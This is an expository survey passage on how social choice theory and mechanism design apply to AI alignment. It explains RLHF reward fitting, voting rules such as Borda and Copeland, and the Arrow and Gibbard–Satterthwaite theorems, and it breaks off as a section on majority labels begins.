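# Computational social choice between AI alignment and economic mechanism design

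## What are social choice, mechanism design and AI alignment, and what do they have in common?

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The standard example is an election, but the same questions arise when a committee ranks job applicants or a city decides whether to build a bridge. Computational social choice adds questions from computer science, such as how long it takes to compute the winner under a given voting rule, or how hard it is for a voter to find a lie that leads to an outcome they prefer. The field took shape in the early 2000s, and *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) traces its name to the announcement of a 2006 workshop in Amsterdam.

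Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for auctions, markets and other institutions whose participants pursue their own interests. The organiser of an auction does not know how much the bidders are willing to pay, and the bidders have reasons to hide it. In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan treats such institutions as instances of social choice, in which many people's preferences are combined into a single outcome. An election selects a candidate, an auction selects who gets the item, and a market selects a new distribution of goods and money.

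AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. Work that draws on social choice mostly concerns how to use people's judgments of a model's outputs to steer its behaviour. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that training on these judgments is a matter of estimating what people want if they all want the same thing and only make occasional mistakes, but that it also settles whose wishes prevail if they want different things.

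### How a model learns from human feedback

Nobody can write down in advance everything a good answer should be, but people are much better at recognising one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) described RLHF as the main method the leading AI companies used to make their language models more capable and controllable.

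The process starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and, usually, on examples of good answers. The developer then collects comparisons from annotators, the people whose judgments are used in training. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Some developers instead ask annotators to rank several responses, then split each ranking into pairs.

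The developer then fits a score to these choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that an annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. In practice, this is done by minimising the penalty $\log(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))})$, summed over all comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ is the one they passed over. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two.

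The result is the reward model, normally a neural network that takes any prompt and response and returns a number. Its purpose is to score responses that no annotator has read, since annotators can compare only a tiny fraction of what a language model might write.

Last comes policy optimisation. A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that earns a high average reward without straying too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

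$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large $\beta$ makes the penalty for this movement small. In the ideal case, where training can set every probability freely, the solution multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the results to add up to one.

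Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely at the start, and 60% of annotators prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry fit scores the first response about 0.41 points higher. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model gives the first response 60% of the time, in proportion to its support. With $\beta$ at 5, it gives it 88% of the time. The fit would be the same if all the annotators agreed that the first response was better but each picked the wrong one 40% of the time by accident, so the fitted rewards don't show whether annotators disagreed or made mistakes. This is why Conitzer and colleagues regard reward fitting on data from diverse people as an opaque or flawed form of preference aggregation.

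### One set of opinions, several winners

Social choice theory starts from a preference profile, the list of everyone's preferences over the same options. A voting rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a winner, a ranking or a lottery over the options. Different rules can return different results for the same profile.

Suppose 100 annotators rank three responses to a delicate question: a direct answer (A), a hedged answer (B) and a refusal (C). 51 annotators rank A over B over C, and the other 49 rank B over C over A.

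Plurality counts first-place votes, so A wins by 51 to 49. We can instead hold a majority vote on each pair of options. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, which makes it the Condorcet winner, an option that defeats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who championed the idea. Copeland's rule ranks options by how many of these pairwise votes they win, so A scores two, B one and C none.

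The Borda count, proposed by Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. A earns two points from each of 51 voters and none from the rest, for a total of 102. B earns one point from each of the 51 and two from each of the other 49, for a total of 149. C earns 49 points, so B, the hedged answer, wins.

| Rule | A (direct) | B (hedged) | C (refusal) | Winner |
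|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: first places | 51 | 49 | 0 | A |
| Copeland: majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda: options ranked below, summed | 102 | 149 | 49 | B |

A bare majority supports the direct answer, but almost half the group ranks it last of the three. Everyone ranks the hedged answer first or second. Whether a model should give the answer that most people want or the one that nobody minds much is a question of values rather than arithmetic. Under idealised conditions, a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry reward model has already settled that question in favour of the Borda count.

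Rules can disagree further, as in a profile of 23 voters and three options from Conitzer and colleagues, where each option wins under some well-known method. Borda elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which compares options two at a time by majority and discards the narrowest result when the results conflict, elects B.

It may seem that one should simply elect the Condorcet winner. The trouble is that there may not be one. Let three voters hold these rankings:

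- Voter 1: A over B over C
- Voter 2: B over C over A
- Voter 3: C over A over B

Majority preferences can form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even when each voter's own ranking is consistent. For example, among three voters, voters 1 and 3 might prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever option the group picks, there is another that two of the three voters prefer.

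Cycles also supply the best argument for Borda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates it with Condorcet's own example of 81 voters, in which A is the Condorcet winner but B has the higher Borda score, 109 to 101. The mathematician Donald Saari sets aside 33 of the voters because their rankings form perfect cycles, which arguably cancel out. Of the remaining 48, 28 rank B first and 20 rank A first. On this view, A beat B only because of voters whose rankings should have had no net effect. Defenders of Condorcet reply that a winner who would lose a straight vote against a rival is unstable. The dispute has remained unsettled for well over two centuries.

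### Arrow's theorem

Until the middle of the twentieth century, writers on voting proposed particular rules and criticized rival ones. In work published in 1951, Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, instead listed properties that a reasonable rule should have and asked which rules have them. His theorem concerns rules that return a ranking of all the options. Economists call these social welfare functions, a confusing name because they need not involve social welfare in the sense of a sum of individual utilities.

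The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile of individual rankings, ties included.
- Social ordering: the output is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
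- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows on every pair in every profile.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

The theorem is that with a finite number of people and more than two options, no rule satisfies all five.

Brandt and colleagues prove it by showing that a decisive coalition can be shrunk to one person. A coalition is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever all the coalition's members do. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. Suppose a decisive coalition is split into two parts. The first part ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and everyone outside the coalition C over A over B. This is Condorcet's cycle with coalitions in place of voters. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group ranks B above C. If the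 group also ranks A above C, it sides with the first part against everyone else. If it does not, it must rank B above A, which sides with the second part against everyone else. Independence and weak Pareto extend this result from one pair in one profile to all pairs in all profiles, so one of the two parts is itself decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

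Every usable rule therefore gives something up. Pairwise majority voting doesn't guarantee a ranking, and Borda violates independence. Suppose that, of the 100 annotators, the 49 who like the hedged answer best move the refusal from second place to last, so that they now rank B over A over C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but A's Borda score rises to 151 while B's stays at 149, so the direct answer wins. This matters for a language model because the "irrelevant" options are whatever other responses happened to be in the training data.

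Two of Arrow's assumptions are worth questioning before we conclude that fair aggregation is hopeless. One is that aggregation can use only people's rankings of the options. Arrow thought it made no sense to add up different people's utilities, so his rules ignore how strongly anyone feels. Much of the welfare analysis of alignment drops that restriction and assumes that utilities exist and can be summed, even if training data reveal them only partly.

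The other assumption is the unrestricted domain. Suppose the options lie on a line, and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and with an odd number of voters they rule out majority cycles. The 100 annotators' preferences are single-peaked if the responses are ordered from direct to hedged to refusal, and the median annotator's favourite is the direct answer. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, presents choosing the median favourite as a way to make honest reporting safe when preferences are single-peaked. This solution works, but few sets of responses to an open question will line up this way, because they differ in tone, length, accuracy and much else.

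### Honest and dishonest votes

So far the voters have told the truth. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* (Conitzer and Walsh, 2016) gives a small example of why they might not. Three voters use plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. Voter 1 will vote for A and voter 2 for B. Voter 3 likes C best, then B, then A. If she votes honestly for C, all three options tie and A, her least favorite, wins. If she votes for B instead, B wins, which she prefers to A.

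A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Plurality is not strategyproof. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about voting rules that take rankings and always return a single winner. If voters may hold any ranking, and at least three options can each win for some combination of rankings, then every strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

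The result is closely related to Arrow's theorem, and Nisan derives it by building a group ranking from any strategyproof rule. Two options are compared by moving both to the top of everyone's ranking and seeing which one the rule elects. Strategyproofness guarantees that these comparisons form a ranking that respects unanimity and independence. Arrow's theorem then implies that one voter dictates the group ranking, and therefore the rule's choice.

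Anyone who trains a model on human judgments therefore cannot eliminate opportunities to gain by lying. Replacing rankings with ratings or another kind of ballot does not help. Gibbard proved more generally that in any procedure without chance, whatever form the messages take, some participant's best message depends on what the others send, unless one person dictates or only two outcomes are possible.

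Still, the theorem has limits that matter for alignment. It shows that some voter could gain by misreporting in some profile, but not how often this happens or how much the voter would need to know about everyone else. It also covers only rules that return one definite winner, whereas a language model's policy is a lottery over responses. Some lotteries are strategyproof without having a fixed dictator. The simplest is random dictatorship, which picks a participant at random and does what that participant wants.

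### Mechanisms, and what money changes

The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the general framework for such problems in 1960. He defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible combination of messages. The outcome includes payments where money is available. A voting rule is a mechanism without payments, and so is a training procedure that turns annotators' labels into a policy.

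Money makes a large difference because it lets people express how much they care and lets the designer charge them for it. Nisan illustrates this with the sale of a single item. Suppose three bidders value it at 100, 80 and 50. If the seller gives it free to whoever names the highest value, all three will exaggerate. If the winner pays their own bid, the first bidder will lower their bid towards 80 and may misjudge and lose. But in a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can do better than to bid their true value. The first bidder's bid determines only whether they win, and the second bidder's bid sets the price at 80. Bidding above 100 could change the outcome only if a rival also bid above 100, and the first bidder would then win by paying more than the item is worth to them. The VCG payment generalises this rule by charging each participant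 for the loss their presence imposes on everyone else.

Even in commerce, payments do not solve every problem. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) uses the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Each knows only their own valuation. If both name a price and split the difference, Erika can gain by asking for more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter by offering less than it is worth to him. When valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best equilibrium of this procedure produces a sale only if Peter values the piano at least 0.25 more than Erika does, so some sales that would benefit both do not happen. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other mechanism does better on average if both parties are free to walk away and nobody subsidises the sale.

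The revelation principle makes it manageable to prove claims about all possible mechanisms, even though their messages could be anything from sealed bids to months of haggling. In Nisan's version, if any mechanism achieves a certain outcome when every participant has a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do), then a strategyproof mechanism that asks people for their preferences achieves the same outcome with the same payments. In the proof, the organiser collects everyone's preferences and plays the strategies they would have chosen for themselves. Lying to the organiser then amounts to playing the wrong strategy in the original game, which never helps. For example, in an auction with a rising price, each bidder should stay in until the price reaches their value, so they may as well tell the auctioneer that value at the start.

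A designer who wants to know whether an outcome is achievable in dominant strategies therefore need only study direct and honest mechanisms. This also applies to feedback for AI models. If no strategyproof rule can weigh annotators' preferences in a particular way, changing the interface will not make that weighting achievable in dominant strategies.

Elections, by contrast, usually do not involve payments, because most societies do not let people buy votes and a vote has no natural price. Annotation is closer to voting than to an auction in this respect. Annotators often earn money, but a wage per task counts as a payment in the mechanism designer's sense only if it varies with what the annotator reports and how the report affects the outcome.

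### What the word "computational" adds

Classical social choice theory paid little attention to how much computation it takes to find the winner. In the late 1980s John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that the amount can be prohibitive under some voting rules. Charles Dodgson's rule, for example, selects the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options in voters' rankings to become a Condorcet winner. Kemeny's rule, another of their examples, selects the ranking that disagrees with the voters' rankings on as few pairs as possible, and with ten options there are already 3.6 million rankings to choose among. Both problems are NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

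Researchers responded with fast approximation methods, which come close to the right answer, and with algorithms that are quick on the cases that tend to occur. They also saw that a rule that is manipulable in theory might be safe in practice if finding a profitable lie is itself NP-hard. This protection is limited because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a would-be manipulator may face an easy one.

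Another difficulty is how much people have to communicate. A full ranking of 1,000 responses settles 499,500 pairwise comparisons, and no annotator will supply that many. Auctions have the same problem. A bidder in an auction of 20 different items may value each combination differently, and there are more than a million combinations. Nisan notes that mechanisms with several rounds of questions can greatly reduce this burden, so the revelation principle, though useful in proofs, is often a poor guide to running a mechanism in practice. *Computational Mechanism Design*, a chapter on electronic markets and automated negotiation, treats the conflict between incentives, computation and communication as the field's central difficulty. RLHF usually asks annotators for one comparison at a time and uses the reward model to predict the rest.

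### The object they share

Behind the election, the auction and the training run is the same mathematical object: a function from reported preferences to an outcome.

| Setting | Who reports | What they report | Outcome | Payments that depend on reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters | A vote or a ranking | A winner | No |
| Auction | Bidders | Bids | Who gets what | Yes |
| RLHF | Annotators | Comparisons of responses | A policy | Not normally |

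One can judge such a function by axioms, such as whether it elects Condorcet winners or ignores irrelevant options, or by welfare, meaning how well off it leaves people in total. These two tests can favour different responses, as the example of the 100 annotators shows. Suppose each annotator gets a utility of 1 from their favourite response and 0 from their last choice. If the 51 who favour the direct answer would be nearly as happy with the hedged one, at 0.9, then the hedged answer yields a total of about 95 and the direct answer 51. If the hedged answer is worth almost nothing to them, the direct answer comes out slightly ahead, by 51 to about 49, even though the rankings are the same in both cases. Finally, one can judge the function by incentives, meaning whether the reports that go into it are likely to be true.

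Halpern and colleagues single out two differences between alignment and the older settings. First, an election has a short list of candidates and everyone entitled to vote may do so, whereas a language model can produce an unlimited number of responses to an unlimited number of prompts, and a small sample of annotators stands in for a much larger public. Most of the reward model's estimates of people's preferences are therefore extrapolations. Second, an election ends once the votes are counted, whereas RLHF goes on to use the aggregated scores to train a policy, which may violate some of the listed axioms even if the reward model satisfies them all.

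## How did the link arise, and which lines of research carry it?

Computer scientists first applied voting theory to the behaviour of AI systems several years before chatbots became common. They wanted machines to make choices in moral dilemmas where people disagree and nobody could write down agreed principles.

### Letting models of people vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, trace the idea to a 2016 position paper by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who suggested treating ethical principles as the preferences of an extra "dummy" member of the group. A year later Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that a system could learn from people's judgments of moral problems, such as those faced by self-driving cars that cannot avoid a crash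 and by kidney exchanges, which arrange swaps between patients whose own donors are incompatible. Where people disagreed, the system's designers could adopt one group's values or combine everyone's, for example by "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote". They hoped that the combined view might be better than any individual's because individual mistakes would cancel out. This is a good reason to combine judgments when people share a standard and sometimes misapply it, but it doesn't help when their standards differ.

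The project had modest aims. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer told an interviewer that rogue AI would not be a viable threat for a long time, and that his team cared about the hard choices people make every day.

Rachel Freedman, Conitzer and others soon tried part of the idea on kidney exchange. They asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of patient, used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a weight to each type, and used the weights to choose among matchings that helped equally many patients. Noothigattu and colleagues objected that preferring a young patient to an old one 90% of the time doesn't make saving the young patient nine times as valuable. The same objection applies to RLHF, which maximises scores from a reward model that are also based on how often people choose one thing over another.

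Noothigattu and colleagues' own system did hold a vote. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a car with failed brakes should spare, and comprised about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million people. The method has four steps:

1. Ask each person to compare pairs of outcomes, described by features such as the number and age of the victims.
2. Fit a model of each person's preferences, which can also rank outcomes the person never saw.
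3. Merge the individual models into one summary model of the population.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary to work out how the population would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

They proved that the choice of voting rule in the last step hardly matters. In their summary model, each outcome has an average utility, and people's rankings vary around these averages because of independent random noise of equal size. The outcome with the highest average then wins, or ties for first place, under plurality, Borda, Copeland and any other rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for rising in someone's ranking.

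This is consistent with the earlier example, in which the same 100 annotators elect a direct answer under one rule and a hedged answer under another, because a summary model of this kind cannot produce such a profile. The kind of disagreement that leads voting rules to choose different winners has already disappeared by the end of the third step, so whose preferences prevail depends on how the designers merge the models.

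*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach at 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that need it. Over a year, donors, recipients, volunteers and staff built models of how they would share out donations. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined these rankings into a recommendation for the staff. In a test on past donations, the system distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. Conitzer notes in *Social Choice for Moral AI* that five members of the team called the approach virtual democracy, because learned models stand in for the voters. The team chose Borda openly, whereas a developer who fits a reward model may be using something like it without knowing. Still, recipient organisations had an interest in rules that favoured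 them, and Borda is not strategyproof.

Two other publications considered alignment in general. Mahendra Prasad's book chapter *Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem* (2018) applied social choice theory to the question of which values an AI system should have. Seth Baum, in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), was more sceptical. Baum argued that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover, so designers must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and cannot leave these decisions to the AI.

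### The turn to language models

Once RLHF had become the usual way to train language models, researchers noticed that it already combined the preferences of people who disagree. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra applied two impossibility theorems to RLHF, Arrow's and one by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen's theorem is about individual rights. It shows that no rule can guarantee, for every possible set of preferences, both that unanimous preferences are respected and that at least two people each have the final say over some pair of options, such as two ways for a model to address them in private.

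A workshop in Berkeley in December 2023 led to the 2024 position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers and mathematicians. They ask which people should give feedback, what form it should take, and how developers should combine it. They expect social choice theory to make AI systems fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to make the systems more accurate on questions of fact, since a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

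Their main proposal is to make aggregation explicit. In a basic version of RLHF, one annotator ranks the responses to each prompt, and the reward model blends the rankings of different annotators. Conitzer and colleagues would instead have a jury rank the same responses, combine the rankings by a voting rule chosen by the developer, and train the reward model on the result. Another version trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample of the public. The most radical version skips fine-tuning. The language model writes many candidate answers to a live prompt, simulated members of the public vote on them, and the user sees the winner. This is close to the 2017 proposal, with a chatbot's answers in place of a car's options. Juries multiply the cost of each label, and the other two versions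 depend on accurate predictions of people's opinions.

The subject grew quickly. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Luise Ge and colleagues list nine independent papers on social choice and RLHF that appeared between September 2023 and May 2024, while they were working on theirs. Three were position papers without technical results.

Also in 2024, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Peking University turned to mechanism design. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* proposes incentive compatibility as a goal of alignment. Rules are incentive-compatible, in their sense, if participants bring about what the designer wants by pursuing their own interests. In their example, two AI agents each want as much cake as possible, and a person wants them to share it equally. If one agent cuts the cake and the other chooses first, the cutter does best to cut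 it in half, so the person gets an equal division without changing what either agent wants.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest using contracts that reward an agent for the result the person wants, and controlling the information an agent receives so that its own goals lead it to the action the person wants. The whole proposal is a research agenda with preliminary ideas for carrying it out. It also depends on rules that the agents cannot evade, since the method in the cake example fails if the cutter can take the whole cake and leave.

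Two surveys from 2026 define the field differently. Halpern and colleagues cover work that identifies the voting rule implicit in a training method, finds its failures or proposes a replacement. They treat the use of AI to help groups deliberate as a complementary agenda, and devote no section to incentives or payments. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, include auctions, learned voting rules and alignment in one field because they share a method. The designer writes the rule as a function with adjustable parameters and improves it in small steps, as in training a neural network. Their 18 open problems are split evenly among auctions, voting rules and alignment.

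However, using the same training method in two settings does not mean that guarantees from one hold in the other. An auction designer can penalise a network for whatever a simulated bidder gains by lying, because that gain is an amount of money. There is no such obvious unit for measuring what an annotator gains from a change in a chatbot's behaviour.

### How far the comparison with elections holds

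*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares elections with RLHF training. Annotators correspond to voters, responses to candidates, and comparisons to ballots, but the outcome is a reward model instead of a winner.

The candidates can be defined in several ways. Conitzer and colleagues consider the few responses that an annotator sees, all possible responses, and probability distributions over responses. Dai and Fleisig prefer prompt-response pairs because the reward model must be able to score any such pair, even though annotators compare only responses to the same prompt.

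Describing options through their features makes an unlimited number of them manageable. Noothigattu and colleagues had already done this for the endlessly many situations a car can face. Dai and Fleisig do the same for text. They represent a response as a list of numbers $a$ and person $i$ as a list of weights $\theta_i$, so that the person's score for the response is the weighted sum $\langle \theta_i, a \rangle$. This lets them restate axioms to cover responses and people outside the training data as well. Unanimity, for example, now requires that if everyone in the population scores $a$ above $a'$ by more than a margin $\varepsilon$, the reward model does so too.

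Dai and Fleisig's restatement of Condorcet consistency changes its meaning, making it closer to maximising social welfare than to majority rule. Their version requires the reward model to favour $a$ over $a'$ if the population's average score for $a$ is higher by more than a given margin. Suppose that 51% of people prefer $a$ by 0.1 points and 49% prefer $a'$ by 1 point. A majority prefers $a$, but the average score for $a'$ is higher by about 0.44 points.

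Sparse comparisons cause more trouble because the reward model has to extrapolate from them. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three kinds of extrapolation: to new responses, to prompts that the developer did not select, and from the annotators to the wider population of users. More comparisons from the same annotators can help with new responses, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative sample of people. Even a perfect voting rule would then combine the wrong people's preferences. Dai and Fleisig add that research on RLHF has concentrated almost entirely on generalisation and neglected how to combine preferences that really differ.

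Strong optimisation can also exaggerate a majority while the ranking stays correct, as in the earlier example with two responses, so axioms about rankings cannot prevent it. Halpern and colleagues therefore judge an alignment method by the policy it produces.

Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing in training than in elections, because there are so many options and the outcome is a set of scores. They cite work on simpler classifiers, where about 10% of participants must coordinate to change the result substantially. This suggests that a lone annotator is unlikely to manipulate training, though an organised group might.

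### Money and honesty

The lines of research that have grown out of this work differ in whether payments are allowed and whose honesty is in doubt. "Nobody" in the table means that researchers assume people's reports are sincere, though they may not be.

| Line of research | Money | Whose honesty is in doubt | Theory it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting rules and welfare in RLHF | No | Nobody | Social choice |
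| Public input on a model's principles | No | Nobody | Social choice |
| Strategic feedback | No | Annotators | Both |
| Payments for honest feedback | Yes | Annotators | Mechanism design |
| Auctions for influence over a model's output | Yes | Paying clients | Both |
| Rules for self-interested AI agents | Optional | AI agents | Mechanism design |

Much of the work on voting rules and welfare comes from Ariel Procaccia's group at Harvard and former collaborators, including Daniel Halpern at Google Research and Evi Micha at the University of Southern California. Procaccia also co-wrote the Moral Machine system and WeBuildAI, and he and Conitzer are two of the editors of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, so a few people account for much of the continuity since 2017. Among newer contributors, Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues replace the reward model's single ranking with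 a lottery from voting theory in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) continues the axiomatic work and includes a counterexample whose proof GPT-6 completed. Research on public input includes Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic asked members of the public to help write a model's principles.

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, at Berkeley and MIT, showed that annotators can have reasons to misreport their preferences in RLHF. Remedies without money draw on both social choice and mechanism design, since they need a voting rule that combines preferences well and leaves people nothing to gain by lying. A developer could also pay annotators for honesty. Conitzer lists peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports compare with those of others, among the topics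 relevant to moral AI. Peer prediction belongs to mechanism design alone, because it elicits honest reports without determining how to combine them.

Paul Dütting and colleagues, mostly at Google, designed an auction in which advertisers' language models write a text together and bid for influence over each next word. The auction must combine the models' word choices, which is a social choice problem, and charge the advertisers, which is a mechanism design problem. Dütting had earlier worked with David Parkes and others on neural networks that learn the rules of ordinary auctions, which involve no voting.

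Some work uses the term "mechanism design" without addressing incentives. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) lists "social choice theory and mechanism design" as one approach and defines it as the quantitative aggregation of stakeholders' preferences. That definition fits WeBuildAI well but leaves out whether stakeholders report their preferences truthfully.

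## Which voting rule does training on human feedback apply, and what are its defects?

Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model combines annotators' judgments into a single ranking of responses, although the developers never choose a voting rule. An and Du note that the fit behaves like a Borda count even when the developers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

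Take a single prompt. To separate the combining of preferences from the other difficulties of training, Halpern and colleagues make two idealising assumptions. The developer knows, for every pair of responses, the share $P(y \succ z)$ of the population that prefers $y$ to $z$, and can give each response any score at all. The two responses in each comparison come independently from the same distribution $D$. The Borda score of a response is then the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from $D$:

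$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[P(y \succ z)\right]$$

A response drawn against itself gets half a win, as in a tie. If all responses are equally likely to be drawn, this score ranks them in the same order as the Borda points in the earlier examples.

If the best-fitting scores $r^*$ are finite, one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The proof of this theorem has four steps, in which $\sigma(t)$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-t})$.

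1. The expected penalty is $L(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\left[P(y \succ z)\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\right]$.
2. Its derivative with respect to the score of one response $y$ is $D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\right]$.
3. At the minimum this derivative is zero, so $\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(z))\right]$. In words, the win rate that the model predicts for each response, averaged over its opponents, equals the true one.
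4. The right-hand side is the function $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\sigma(t-r^*(z))\right]$ evaluated at $t = r^*(y)$. This function is the same for every response and always rises with $t$, so a higher Borda score means a higher fitted score, and vice versa.

In the earlier example of 100 annotators, 51 rank a direct answer (A) over a hedged answer (B) over a refusal (C), while 49 rank B over C over A. The best fit gives C a score of 0, A about 0.80 and B about 1.51. These scores imply that 33% of annotators prefer A to B and 69% prefer A to C, when the true figure is 51% for both. Step 3 guarantees only that the average of the two predictions is correct, and it is, at 51%. The model can still get individual comparisons wrong, and here it wrongly predicts that a majority prefers the hedged answer to the direct one.

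Policy optimisation then widens the gap. If the three responses start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model gives the hedged answer 58% of the time, the direct answer 29% and the refusal 13%. If $\beta$ is 5, it gives the hedged answer 97% of the time and the direct answer, the majority's favourite, less than 3%.

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity in step 3 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and others restated it later. All of them assumed that the comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in close to its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF in 2023.

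The condition that the scores are finite can fail. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, raising its score always improves the fit, so no best score exists. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, fix this by adding a small penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}r(y)^2$ for large scores. The penalty adds $\lambda r^*(y)$ to the right-hand side of step 3, which still rises with the score, so the ranking is still Borda's.

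A more serious condition concerns which pairs annotators see. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the data contain only comparisons of A with B and of B with C, the fit puts A first. By the same reasoning, if the data contain only comparisons of B with C and of C with A, the fit puts B first. The developer can therefore change the winner by choosing different pairs, even if every annotator's preferences stay the same.

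### What Borda rewards and what it overlooks

A response earns a high Borda score when many people prefer it to many of the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and the typical loser as a response that some people love and others hate. They also report the classic criticism that Borda favors bland options over distinctive ones. For a chatbot, the bland option may well be a response that hedges instead of taking a position.

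Under this rule, an option that a clear majority ranks first can lose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example in which three people out of five rank blue over red over green, and the other two rank red over green over blue. With two points for each first place and one for each second place, red beats blue by seven points to six.

Under the Borda count, larger majorities can lose when there are more options. Suppose a share $p$ of voters rank A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. With $m$ options, A wins only if $p$ exceeds $(m-1)/m$. This threshold is two thirds with three options and 90% with ten. A developer who compares ten responses per prompt could reject the response that 89% of annotators like best. This is an extreme case because the remaining 11% must rank that response below all nine others. Such rankings are most plausible when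 the minority has a moral or political objection to the response and would prefer almost any other.

Like any rule based on rankings, Borda also ignores how strongly people feel. It gives voters with a stake in the result a reason to rank a strong rival to their favorite last, even if they don't think it is the worst.

### How majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

Some developers ask several annotators about the same pair of responses and keep only the majority's verdict. This changes the voting rule that training applies.

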